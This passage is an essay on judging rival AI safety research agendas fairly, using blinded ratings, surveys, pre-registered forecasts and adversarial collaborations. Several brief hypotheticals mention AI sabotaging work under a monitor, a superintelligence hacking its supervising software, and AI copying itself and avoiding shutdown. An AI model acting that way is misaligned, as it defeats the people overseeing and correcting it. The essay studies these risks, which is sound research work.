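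One way to catch this is to imagine that the same person, with the same income, had reached the opposite conclusion. If Laing would have trusted an essay by the founders of Mechanize that agreed with Yudkowsky, he would have a good reason, because the essay would go against their interests. Someone who accepts a self-serving argument from MIRI but would reject an equally self-serving one from MIRI's critics doesn't have that reason.

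Pointing out an accuser's motives doesn't refute the accusation, any more than the accusation refuted the original view. The exchange can also go on indefinitely, with each side citing the other's motives. A week into the discussion, Bouchard, who had recommended the essay to others, complained that only one comment had addressed its substance.

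## Checking a low rating with explicit criteria and independent raters

People can argue about motives for weeks without learning whether the research is any good. A critic can instead state exactly what the rating measures and let other people repeat the rating. The simplest ways to do this need no new experiment.

### Would success make the hard problem smaller?

Soares used one such check, which we can call the success test, throughout his review of the field. He considered whether the hard problem would be smaller if an agenda met its own goals. He welcomed Wentworth's work on natural abstractions because it would address the hard problem "if it succeeded by its own lights", although he expected it to fail. In the formula w = p × r − h, the test concerns r, the value of success, and ignores p, the chance of success. It identifies critics who confuse the two, such as someone who calls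 an agenda irrelevant but objects only that it is too difficult.

Outsiders can apply the test too. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers about 70 agendas. According to its *Methodology* page, the reviewers guessed which alignment problems each agenda would affect if it succeeded, using a list by the researcher David Dalrymple. The entry on unlearning, which tries to erase dangerous knowledge or abilities from a model, lists three of these problems, including that a superintelligence could hack the software that supervises it. The entry also links to a paper arguing that existing evaluations of unlearning are inconclusive. That criticism is about whether unlearning works, so it bears on p. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would rediscover whatever its developers had erased is disputing r, and better evaluations on current models would not answer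 that objection.

Arb Research's labels are rough because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and were not specialists in most of the topics, though they asked 50 technical researchers for a quick review. But they wrote down their guesses, so a reader who disagrees can say which one is wrong.

The easiest way to game the test is to change what counts as success. Soares thought the plan to make AI truthful would contribute nothing to the hard problem, but he wrote that getting a highly capable AI to answer questions truthfully and predictably would be an enormous advance. He rejected the plan because it had no method for keeping the AI truthful once its abilities began to grow rapidly. The plan therefore passes if success means producing the finished AI, but not if it means completing only the work its supporters had described. Supporters will tend to prefer the first definition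 and critics the second. In a fairer version, every camp would name a specific result it hopes to reach in the next few years, and the plans would be rated on how much those results would help.

Critics can also rate an agenda unfairly by demanding that it solve the hard problem alone. Soares expected interpretability to be a "force-multiplier" for some other plan. Such research could never meet that demand, but it might well make the problem smaller.

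### Applying the same standard to one's own agenda

A critic who has chosen a criterion can also apply it to work they like, to check for a double standard. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the review, asked Soares why natural abstractions counted as an attempt to solve the central problem when Eric Drexler's proposal for a language that AI systems could share did not. Soares answered that Drexler hoped to keep AI systems too limited to cause the problem, whereas Wentworth was trying to identify the concepts of a system that had already become very capable. People can reject that distinction, but because Soares stated it, they can check whether he applied it consistently.

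Soares was fairly critical of his own side. He wrote that the approaches MIRI supported addressed pieces of the problem that were too small, and made progress too slowly, to improve humanity's odds by much. He had also tried to solve the problem himself for a few years and failed.

He was still using his own standard, though, which was whether a method would help after the sharp left turn. An empirical researcher might instead judge an agenda by whether anyone would notice if the research were going wrong. Experiments on current models do fairly well by that standard, and much of agent foundations does badly. Researchers can game the same-standard test by picking a standard that their own work already meets, so judging their own agenda by the rival's favourite standard is more revealing.

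Researchers may also expect too much of their own work. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed people who had just submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. They reminded respondents that the conference had accepted about 21% of papers in recent years, then asked how likely theirs was to get in. The median answer was 70%, but the conference accepted 25.8%. Among papers given more than a 35% chance, those with higher estimates were no more likely to be accepted. Even the senior authors whom the conference had invited to oversee reviewing had an average squared error of 0.33, worse than the roughly 0.19 they would have scored by answering 25% every time.

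The survey got answers for only 27% of possible author-paper pairs, and some authors may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked. Authors may also have judged their papers accurately but misjudged how reviewers would respond. The study did not measure how researchers rate rivals, but it suggests that a critic who gives a rival agenda a low p and their own a much higher one should recheck the estimate for their own.

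### Stating the rival's case

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, in which a critic tries to state a rival's position so well that the people who hold it accept the statement as their own. The test detects when a critic has dismissed a position that nobody holds.

Soares admitted that he had put less effort into passing such tests than would be virtuous. Showing drafts to the researchers had delayed him. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who worked on how an AI should extend its goals to new situations, asked him to quote them instead of paraphrasing. He did, and it took enough time that he decided it wasn't worth doing for everyone.

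He probably failed the test on truthfulness. In his version, a supporter suggests asking AI systems whether they are plotting to deceive anyone. The proposal's coauthor replied that this was "more a hypothetical sideshow than a real plan". The coauthor also thought the research might produce useful knowledge, because some hard parts of truthfulness would overlap with hard parts of alignment. The imagined supporter never mentions this benefit. But the coauthor agreed that the proposal had not been an attempt to solve the hard problem. How accurately a critic states a case does not settle whether the critic is right about its weakness.

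Both sides can game this test. The critic can memorise the rival's favourite phrases, or have a language model write the statement. The rival can reject every summary that leaves the position open to criticism. To prevent this, an organiser could mix critics' statements with those of real supporters and ask members of the rival camp to guess which are which. The critics pass if the guesses are no better than chance. Follow-up questions in a live conversation would make borrowed answers easier to spot.

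In a simpler test, reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) had about 125 alignment researchers rate how promising they found various research directions and predict how the community as a whole would rate them. The researchers predicted these ratings accurately. They knew that their peers were keenest on interpretability and on evaluations, which test what models can and will do, and least keen on theory. They were worse at predicting other opinions. For example, most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years but thought their peers did. These results don't show that the researchers could have passed an ideological Turing test, because people can know how popular an agenda is without understanding why anyone believes in it.

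### How a blinded rating would work

All these checks rely on the critic's cooperation. A blinded rating asks many people to judge the same projects without knowing whose they are:

1. Members of each camp agree on written criteria before they see any projects. The criteria cover relevance, chance of success and possible harm separately.
2. Someone who will not be rating removes names, employers and funders, and rewrites the descriptions in a common format.
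3. Raters from several camps, and some from outside AI safety, score every project without discussing it.
4. An analyst compares how each camp scored its own projects and everyone else's.

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI couldn't make the last comparison, because its reviewers scored work from only one camp.

Suppose theorists and empirical researchers each rate two theory projects and two experimental ones, on a scale from 0 to 10. These are the invented average scores:

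| Raters | Theory A | Theory B | Experiment A | Experiment B | Average for theory | Average for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorists | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Empirical researchers | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The theorists are harsher overall, with an average of 4.5 across all four projects compared with 6.5 for the empirical researchers. This difference makes the camps appear to agree about theory and makes only the theorists look unfair. We can remove it by adding 1 to every score from a theorist and subtracting 1 from every score from an empirical researcher. Theory then gets 7 from theorists and 5 from empirical researchers, while experiments get 4 and 6. After this adjustment, each camp rates its own work 2 points higher than the other camp does.

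A single number captures this favouritism. Theorists put theory 3 points above experiments, and empirical researchers put it 1 point below:

(6 − 3) − (6 − 7) = 4

Statisticians call this the interaction between the rater's camp and the project's camp. If the theorists were just harsher raters, they would score every project lower by the same amount. The gap between theory and experiment ratings would then be the same in both camps, and the interaction would be zero.

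The interaction doesn't show which camp is responsible. The same scores could arise if both camps were equally severe and only the theorists were unfair, which is how the table looked at first. Outside raters can help. If they gave theory an average of 6 and experiments 5, their gap of 1 point would be halfway between the theorists' 3 and the empirical researchers' −1, which suggests that both camps lean towards their own work. But outsiders from machine learning may be accustomed to judging research by its experiments, so they aren't perfectly neutral.

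Blinding raters to authorship doesn't hide what kind of work they are rating. Any alignment researcher will recognise agent foundations from the mathematics, so removing names should reduce favouritism towards friends and prestigious employers more than loyalty to a method. In such a small field, raters may even recognise individual projects, so the organisers should ask them to guess the authors and check whether those who guessed correctly gave different scores.

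The study would also need many raters, because judgments of research vary a great deal even without rivalry. When two coauthors in the NeurIPS survey ranked the same pair of their joint papers, they disagreed 32% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random ranking. Rastogi and colleagues report that the conference also sent a tenth of its papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. Suppose each score in the invented study varies by about 2 points for reasons unrelated to camp. With ten raters per camp, the margin of error for the interaction would be nearly 2 points either way, so the study could detect an interaction of 4 points but not one of 1.

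Raters who know the purpose of the study can hide their favouritism by rating a rival's project generously. Organisers can bias the result before the rating starts, by comparing one camp's best work with another's worst or by adding a criterion that theory will rarely meet, such as measurable progress within two years. Letting each camp nominate its own projects would prevent the unfair comparison, and having the camps agree on the criteria makes it harder to add a biased one.

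### Why favouritism would not prove motivated reasoning

An interaction shows that raters favour their own camp's kind of work, but not why. The invented newcomers from earlier are unbiased, yet they produce an interaction because they joined the camp they already preferred. On average, each camp gave its own work a weight 0.26 higher than its rival's, so the interaction is 0.26 + 0.26 = 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. An interaction may also arise because raters understand their own camp's work better or define the hard problem differently.

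Rating experiments on separate criteria can narrow down why theorists score them low. Suppose theorists give experiments low marks for relevance but agree with everyone else about which ones were well designed. Their low marks then look like an honest disagreement about whether results from current models carry over to far more capable ones. If theorists also mark down the design, that disagreement explains less of the pattern, because they can judge design without any opinion about superintelligence.

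Even then, ordinary confirmation bias could explain the low rating. To separate the effect of what raters want to be true from the effect of what they already believe, someone would need to compare raters with different stakes, as Kunda did in the caffeine study.

### What existing surveys measured

The most detailed ratings of research directions come from O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, a project led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents scored each area's importance and tractability separately, from 1 to 5.

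The importance question, which was close to the success test, was whether solving an area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability question was whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that these definitions may disadvantage long-term research.

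| Area | Importance | Tractability | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 10 |
| Embedded agency (agents that are part of the world they reason about) | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Interpreting a model's features and circuits | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6 or 7 |

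It helps to keep the scores for importance and tractability separate. For example, raters thought eliciting latent knowledge was nearly as important as monitoring AI agents but much less tractable, so it ranked only 39th when O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two scores.

We can't use these numbers to see how camps rate each other. The survey asked people to rate only areas they knew well, so nearly every score comes from someone with expertise in that area or a closely related one. All but one of the respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable, which we would expect whether people choose promising fields or overrate the fields they have chosen. O'Brien and colleagues noted that they couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own areas, because the survey was anonymous.

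People who knew an area well could still disagree about it. The seven who rated the importance of interpreting features and circuits gave scores with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, which is very large on a five-point scale.

Many of the averages also come from very few people's ratings. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, predicting what new abilities larger models will have. Another 29 areas, including all those on fairness, privacy and ethics, had too few ratings to rank, and a reader could easily mistake their absence from the ranking for a low score.

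Berg and colleagues asked researchers about directions other than their own, but did not report the results by the respondent's agenda. They reported that people less willing to wait for money liked theory slightly more (a correlation of 0.19), but not whether theorists liked it more. They had looked for many patterns, so a correlation that small could easily be due to chance. They recruited almost all respondents through a post on LessWrong, which may have missed researchers who don't read the forum.

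They also disclosed that their company, AE Studio, pursues neglected approaches to alignment, which they thought would probably fall into the unpopular theory category. They suspected that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is more tangible and prestigious. This resembles Wentworth's explanation, and the survey didn't test it either. The anonymised data are public, so others can look for differences between camps if the answers show clearly enough what each respondent works on.

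Interviews give richer reasons than scores do but are harder to compare. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which has no scores, draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The experts were most excited about interpretability, evaluations and governance research, and one common complaint was that the field had relied too much on theoretical argument. Several criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI took part. The interviewer had approached some of its staff, found none available, and called their absence especially problematic.

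*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) drew on a much larger group, including dozens of researchers from universities and AI developers. Its organisers revised the document over several rounds of comments to set out points of broad consensus. This helps a government that wants to know what most experts support, but it tends to leave out the disagreements that a study of rival camps would need.

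The survey closest to the blinded design split its ratings by discipline, not by agenda. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, of whom 32 were technical, 26 sociotechnical (studying AI together with the people and institutions around it), 25 in governance and 10 in ethics or philosophy. For each of four possible harms from AI, participants rated how useful it is to study people directly, for instance by testing a safety measure with users, and how useful methods such as automated benchmarks are.

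For serious and imminent harms, sociotechnical researchers rated studies of people 0.74 points more useful than the alternatives. The gap was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers (p = 0.017). This difference is an interaction, like the one in the invented example, so it isn't affected by one group rating more harshly overall. For harms that are serious but not imminent, such as human extinction, both gaps were 0.33 points smaller, leaving 0.41 points for sociotechnical researchers and 0.09 for technical researchers, who by that estimate saw almost no difference between the methods.

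Bo and colleagues describe technical researchers as undervaluing studies of people, but the ratings are equally consistent with sociotechnical researchers overvaluing them. Bo and colleagues themselves have expertise in such studies and want the field to do more of them. Governance researchers, who belong to neither group, were closer to the technical researchers. Their gap was 0.24 points smaller than the sociotechnical researchers' gap, although this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.084).

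In 17 follow-up interviews, some people gave reasons unrelated to loyalty. A governance researcher thought that existing trials of how people interact with AI were badly designed, and a technical researcher pointed out that companies update their models too often to put every version through human testing. Others were less familiar with qualitative methods, and one suspected that such evidence was easier to manipulate. Another technical researcher avoided studies of people because she wanted acceptance as a theorist and feared that colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. We can't infer from her choice that she thought the method was less useful.

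## Tests that opposing camps agree on in advance

Ratings can reveal favouritism between camps, but they can't show which camp is right about the research. That requires a test whose result could count against either side. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design such a test together and agree beforehand what each result would mean. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* credits the term to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

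A thorough version has six steps:

1. Each side describes the other's position until the other side accepts the description.
2. The two sides look for a question on which they expect different answers.
3. They write down how to measure the answer and how far each result should change each side's mind.
4. They publish this plan before anyone has seen the results.
5. People who favour neither side collect and analyse the data.
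6. Each side publishes its own reading of the results alongside the neutral one.

The third step limits later excuses. Suppose Anna, the invented theorist, thinks there is a 20% chance that a method for detecting deception will carry over to far more capable models. She expects the method to pass a proposed test 80% of the time if it will carry over, and 30% of the time if it won't. Bayes' rule then commits her to these estimates:

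After a pass: (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 40%

After a failure: (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 7%

If Anna had not committed in advance, she could have dismissed a pass by saying that any method would have passed, and taken a failure as confirming her doubts. Those reactions are inconsistent, because a test that can lower her estimate must also be able to raise it. Even with a commitment, she can still complain that somebody ran the test badly, so both sides also need to approve the methods.

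### The forecasting study

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagree about AI risk. In a 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters (generalists with excellent records on short-range questions) spent four months discussing threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side substantially changed the other's views, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

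Critics of the tournament suspected that the participants hadn't engaged enough, so the institute tried a smaller, more intensive format in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024) recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of the worried participants and approved others.

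Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates of the long-term risk. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes. Everyone made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four detailed questions.

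The main question was whether AI would cause human extinction or a near-permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussions accounted for little of this small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously.

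Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Afterwards, each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, though some participants still felt that the other side had misunderstood them.

The table gives each group's median forecasts on some of the cruxes. The last two columns show the estimated risk of catastrophe if the answer turns out to be yes and if it is no.

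| Will this happen by 2030? | Chance of yes: worried | Chance of yes: sceptics | Risk if yes / no: worried | Risk if yes / no: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
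| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

The question about dangerous abilities did most to bring the groups together, but the effect was small. One pair of participants, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, shows why. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found those abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, so they would disagree more. If evaluators didn't find them, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Combining their forecasts gives a 22% chance that evaluators will find the abilities, so the expected gap is

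0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

or about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues, who used a logarithmic measure, put the reduction at about 5%.

Of the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of the five alignment researchers (Christiano, Soares, Ngo, Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah) halved their estimates, the median worried participant would lower their own to 6%, but the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. In-group bias could produce this pattern, but Rosenberg and colleagues thought it more likely that participants would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new information.

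Most of the questions run until 2030, including the one about dangerous abilities, which will resolve sooner if an evaluator reports all three. Both groups' forecasts on mathematics have already proved too cautious, as AI systems have solved many long-open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. But neither group had expected the answer to matter much, as the table shows. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The experts' closer forecast counts in their favour, but it doesn't show that they are right about extinction.

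These participants disagreed about how dangerous AI is, not about whose research is useful. Still, part of their dispute closely resembles the one between theorists and empirical researchers. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as one possible reason why so few people changed their minds, but they didn't test for it, and different priors would also explain that result.

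### Two theories of consciousness

Consciousness research is a fuller example because the opponents there ran an experiment and some critics call one side's theory worthless. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* cites a 2022 review that listed 22 theories of consciousness based on the biology of the brain. Two of the best known are integrated information theory (IIT), led by Giulio Tononi, and global neuronal workspace theory, led by Stanislas Dehaene.

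According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself as a unified whole, and a quantity called phi measures this capacity. IIT's supporters think the relevant network lies mainly towards the back of the brain. Workspace theorists think people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is especially important for this.

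Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory joined neutral researchers in the Cogitate Consortium. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan, with Tononi and Dehaene among its co-authors. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*.

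The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with functional MRI in 120 people, with magnetic sensors outside the head in 102, and with electrodes inside the skull in 34 patients with epilepsy. Neutral teams collected and analysed all the data. For the MRI and magnetic recordings, they refined their analyses on a third of the data and ran the final tests on the rest.

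| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | At the back, and the prefrontal cortex adds nothing | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Both areas held the type of image, but only the back clearly held its orientation |
| What happens while the image stays on screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the image appears and again when it vanishes | Some activity at the back lasted, and the prefrontal cortex responded at the start but not at the end |
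| Which areas synchronise? | Visual areas at the back, throughout | The prefrontal cortex and specialised visual areas, briefly | The planned measure supported neither theory |

Both theories failed an important prediction. The biggest problem for workspace theory was that the main analysis found the predicted response to the image vanishing at none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes, although the same analysis detected it elsewhere in the brain. IIT's most serious failure was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain, because under IIT a network's connections help determine what a person experiences. This failure is a little easier to excuse, since only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas that the prediction concerned. A second measure, which the researchers had not planned to rely on, did find brief links to the prefrontal cortex that fit workspace theory.

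The plan also allowed each theory to survive a failed prediction. Nobody can yet test the mathematical core of either theory directly, so the experiment tested claims about where and when each theory's mechanism operates in the brain. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that theorists could move the mechanism to another part of the brain without changing the core. They declined to give a verdict and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that neither theory's central prediction held up fully and attributes much of the failure to the measurements.

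### The pseudoscience letter

In September 2023, a few months after the consortium announced its first results, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected that news coverage had presented IIT as a leading, well-tested theory when the experiment had tested only peripheral claims. They also thought the theory had implausible implications, such as that an inactive grid of logic gates could be conscious. They warned that people might rely on it in decisions about coma patients, abortion or research on lab-grown brain tissue.

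The letter was therefore partly a dispute about attention. Some signatories, such as Hakwan Lau, had worked on competing theories and could expect more interest in their own work if IIT lost standing, though many others had no theory of their own to promote. This conflict of interest is a reason to discount the bare label "pseudoscience", but not the objection that the core of the theory is untested, which the consortium itself had conceded.

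The philosopher David Chalmers, a member of the consortium, agreed that IIT had many problems but compared the accusation to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". He thought it was disproportionate and would damage the whole field. Others also worried that funders and universities, which had only recently begun to take consciousness research seriously, would not distinguish one disreputable theory from the rest.

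The critics restated their case in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. Tononi and colleagues replied in the same journal that the accusation was a symptom of a crisis in the prevailing view that consciousness is a kind of computation. This reply explains why opponents might be hostile, but it doesn't answer their complaint about testing. The motive charges that AI safety researchers make against each other have the same weakness.

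The joint experiment showed that IIT can make risky predictions about the brain, since one of them failed. This counts against the claim that the theory is entirely pseudoscience. But the experiment didn't test its central claim, that consciousness is integrated information, so a critic can accept every result and still call that claim untestable. Workspace theory did no better, and almost nobody calls it pseudoscience. The two camps have kept working together. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, set out a further test in monkeys and mice, and Tononi is again an author.

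### A dismissal that predicts little early evidence

An alignment version of the Cogitate study would be harder because the AI systems in dispute do not exist yet, whereas the consortium could study existing brains. Soares wrote that his model "does not predict that we get all that much more advance evidence" before the sharp left turn, when he expects most current methods to stop working.

In terms of Bayes' rule, he expects roughly the same results from current models as his opponents do. If a well-behaved model is 90% likely on his view and 95% likely on theirs, seeing one should barely change anyone's mind. Someone who starts at 50% would lower their confidence in Soares's view only to

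0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95) ≈ 49%

Even ten such observations, if they were independent, would take it down only to about 37%.

A claim can be hard to test and still be true. If a bridge will collapse only under a load heavier than any it has carried, years of safe crossings won't reveal the fault. An engineer who predicts the collapse can fairly point this out, but other people need some reason besides the prediction to believe the engineer. Usually they can test the steel or check the calculations.

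Researchers can also check parts of Soares's argument. As models improve, they can look for early signs that abilities are coming from sources other than training, or that the tools that once interpreted a model's concepts are starting to fail. If they find none, he could still reply that the break he expects will come later. He invited Ngo and Shah to compare lists of training methods with him, and said he would revise his view if one of theirs surprised him.

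His opponents, who expect today's methods to keep working, can similarly explain a failure as a bug that the next version will fix, and may go on doing so until the systems are too capable to correct. If we discount Soares's dismissal because no early result could refute it, we should equally discount a confidence in current methods that no failure could reduce.

### Forecasts that camps could register now

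Camps that can't agree on a decisive test could still record forecasts about smaller questions. A useful forecast includes the method, model, measurement, pass mark and deadline, along with what each camp would conclude from the result.

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of a current model's attempts at sabotage in a test, with false alarms on 1% of harmless actions. Before the next generation of models comes out, two camps forecast whether the same monitor, without retraining, will catch at least 80% of that generation's attempts at the same rate of false alarms. Theorists say there is a 30% chance and empirical researchers say 75%. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means it happened and 0 means it didn't:

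If the monitor passes: theorists (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49, empirical researchers (1 − 0.75)² ≈ 0.06

If it fails: theorists 0.30² = 0.09, empirical researchers 0.75² ≈ 0.56

Lower scores are better. One result could be luck, but the average scores over 20 or 30 forecasts on different methods would show which camp better understood how quickly methods lose effectiveness.

The forecasts should cover every camp's work. Wentworth's hypothesis that very different minds form many of the same concepts implies that models with different designs and training data should represent the world in similar ways. Theorists could predict how similar these representations will be, and whether an empirical team will use one of their results to design an experiment within three years. People who want a halt could forecast whether governments will agree to one and what difference it would make. In the 2023 study, the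 median worried participant gave an enforced international pause of at least six months a 5% chance by 2030, and would have put the risk of catastrophe at 9% if it happened and about 22% if it didn't. The pause alone wouldn't account for that whole difference, because a world that agreed to one would probably be more careful in other ways.

Registering a forecast achieves little if both sides expect the same thing, as they did when MIRI predicted that its reviewers would be unimpressed. Camps could also pick only easy questions about their own methods, so it would be better for each camp to choose half. Outsiders may need an AI company's help to test its newest model, and the company could spoil the test by training the model on similar cases.

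Each camp should also say in advance how much the results would change its quality weights. A theorist might agree to raise the weight for monitoring from 0.05 to 0.15 if most monitors survive two generations. If the theorist says no number of generations would change the weight, funders at least learn that the disagreement is about the final jump to superhuman systems, which more experiments of this kind won't resolve.

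### Publishing results against one's own agenda

Researchers can also show good faith without an opponent's help, by publishing evidence that their own approach isn't working. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this in March 2025 with a report on sparse autoencoders.

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Single numbers are hard to interpret because a model usually spreads each concept over many of them and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations x as a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f. In a common version, training minimises

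‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

where x̂ is the rebuilt list, the entries of f can't be negative, and λ sets how strongly the training favours zeros. Researchers hope that each entry of f will stand for one recognisable concept, such as a language or an intention to deceive.

DeepMind had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, and in 2024 it released hundreds of trained ones for others to use. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that learns a weighted sum of the raw activations. The probe did better, especially on kinds of request that weren't in its training data. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half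 of the gap. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still thought they could be useful for exploring unfamiliar data.

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and other members of the team explained a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had moved away from attempting near-complete reverse-engineering of models, and now preferred to start from a specific safety problem, use the simplest method that might solve it, and measure progress on tasks with a clear result.

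A report like this is valuable partly because failures often go unpublished. Suppose a method fails half of its 20 tests, and its supporters publish every success but only one failure in five. Readers will see ten successes and two failures, and conclude that the method works 83% of the time. Readers have more reason to trust a team's reported successes if the team also publishes its failures.

The report is good evidence that the researchers could give up a favoured method, but it doesn't show that the team's members are free of bias. They kept their jobs and moved on to other interpretability research. A small nonprofit whose donors pay for a single method would have risked much more by admitting that it had disappointed. MIRI took a risk closer to that in 2020, when it announced that its main research programme had largely failed. In both cases, people abandoned a particular approach without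 having to think better of a rival camp.

Events have so far gone roughly as Soares feared in 2022, when he wrote that progress in interpretability was "consistent with never hitting the more ambitious targets". The DeepMind team later retreated from such a target, and some critics of interpretability might feel vindicated. But Soares didn't predict that sparse autoencoders would lose to simpler probes, and he mainly doubted that interpretability tools would keep working after a sudden leap in abilities. The DeepMind experiment tested one technique on models that hadn't made such a leap. Its result lowers p, the chance that this technique achieves its aims, but is little evidence about r, the value of understanding a model's internals if someone succeeds.

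The winning tool also reads a model's internal activations, so the result doesn't support the view that looking inside models is pointless. It doesn't make agent foundations more promising either. Soares wanted more interpretability research, and he might see the turn towards practical problems as bad news, since it leaves fewer people working on the ambitious version that he thought could address the hard problem.

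Optimism about sparse autoencoders extended beyond the people who built them. Gietelink Oldenziel, who favoured theory, had called them exciting three months before the report. A critic who had predicted in 2024 that they would lose to linear probes at detecting harmful requests would deserve much more credit now than one who had said only that interpretability wouldn't solve alignment. The second prediction had no deadline and would have been as consistent with success on that task as it is with the failure.
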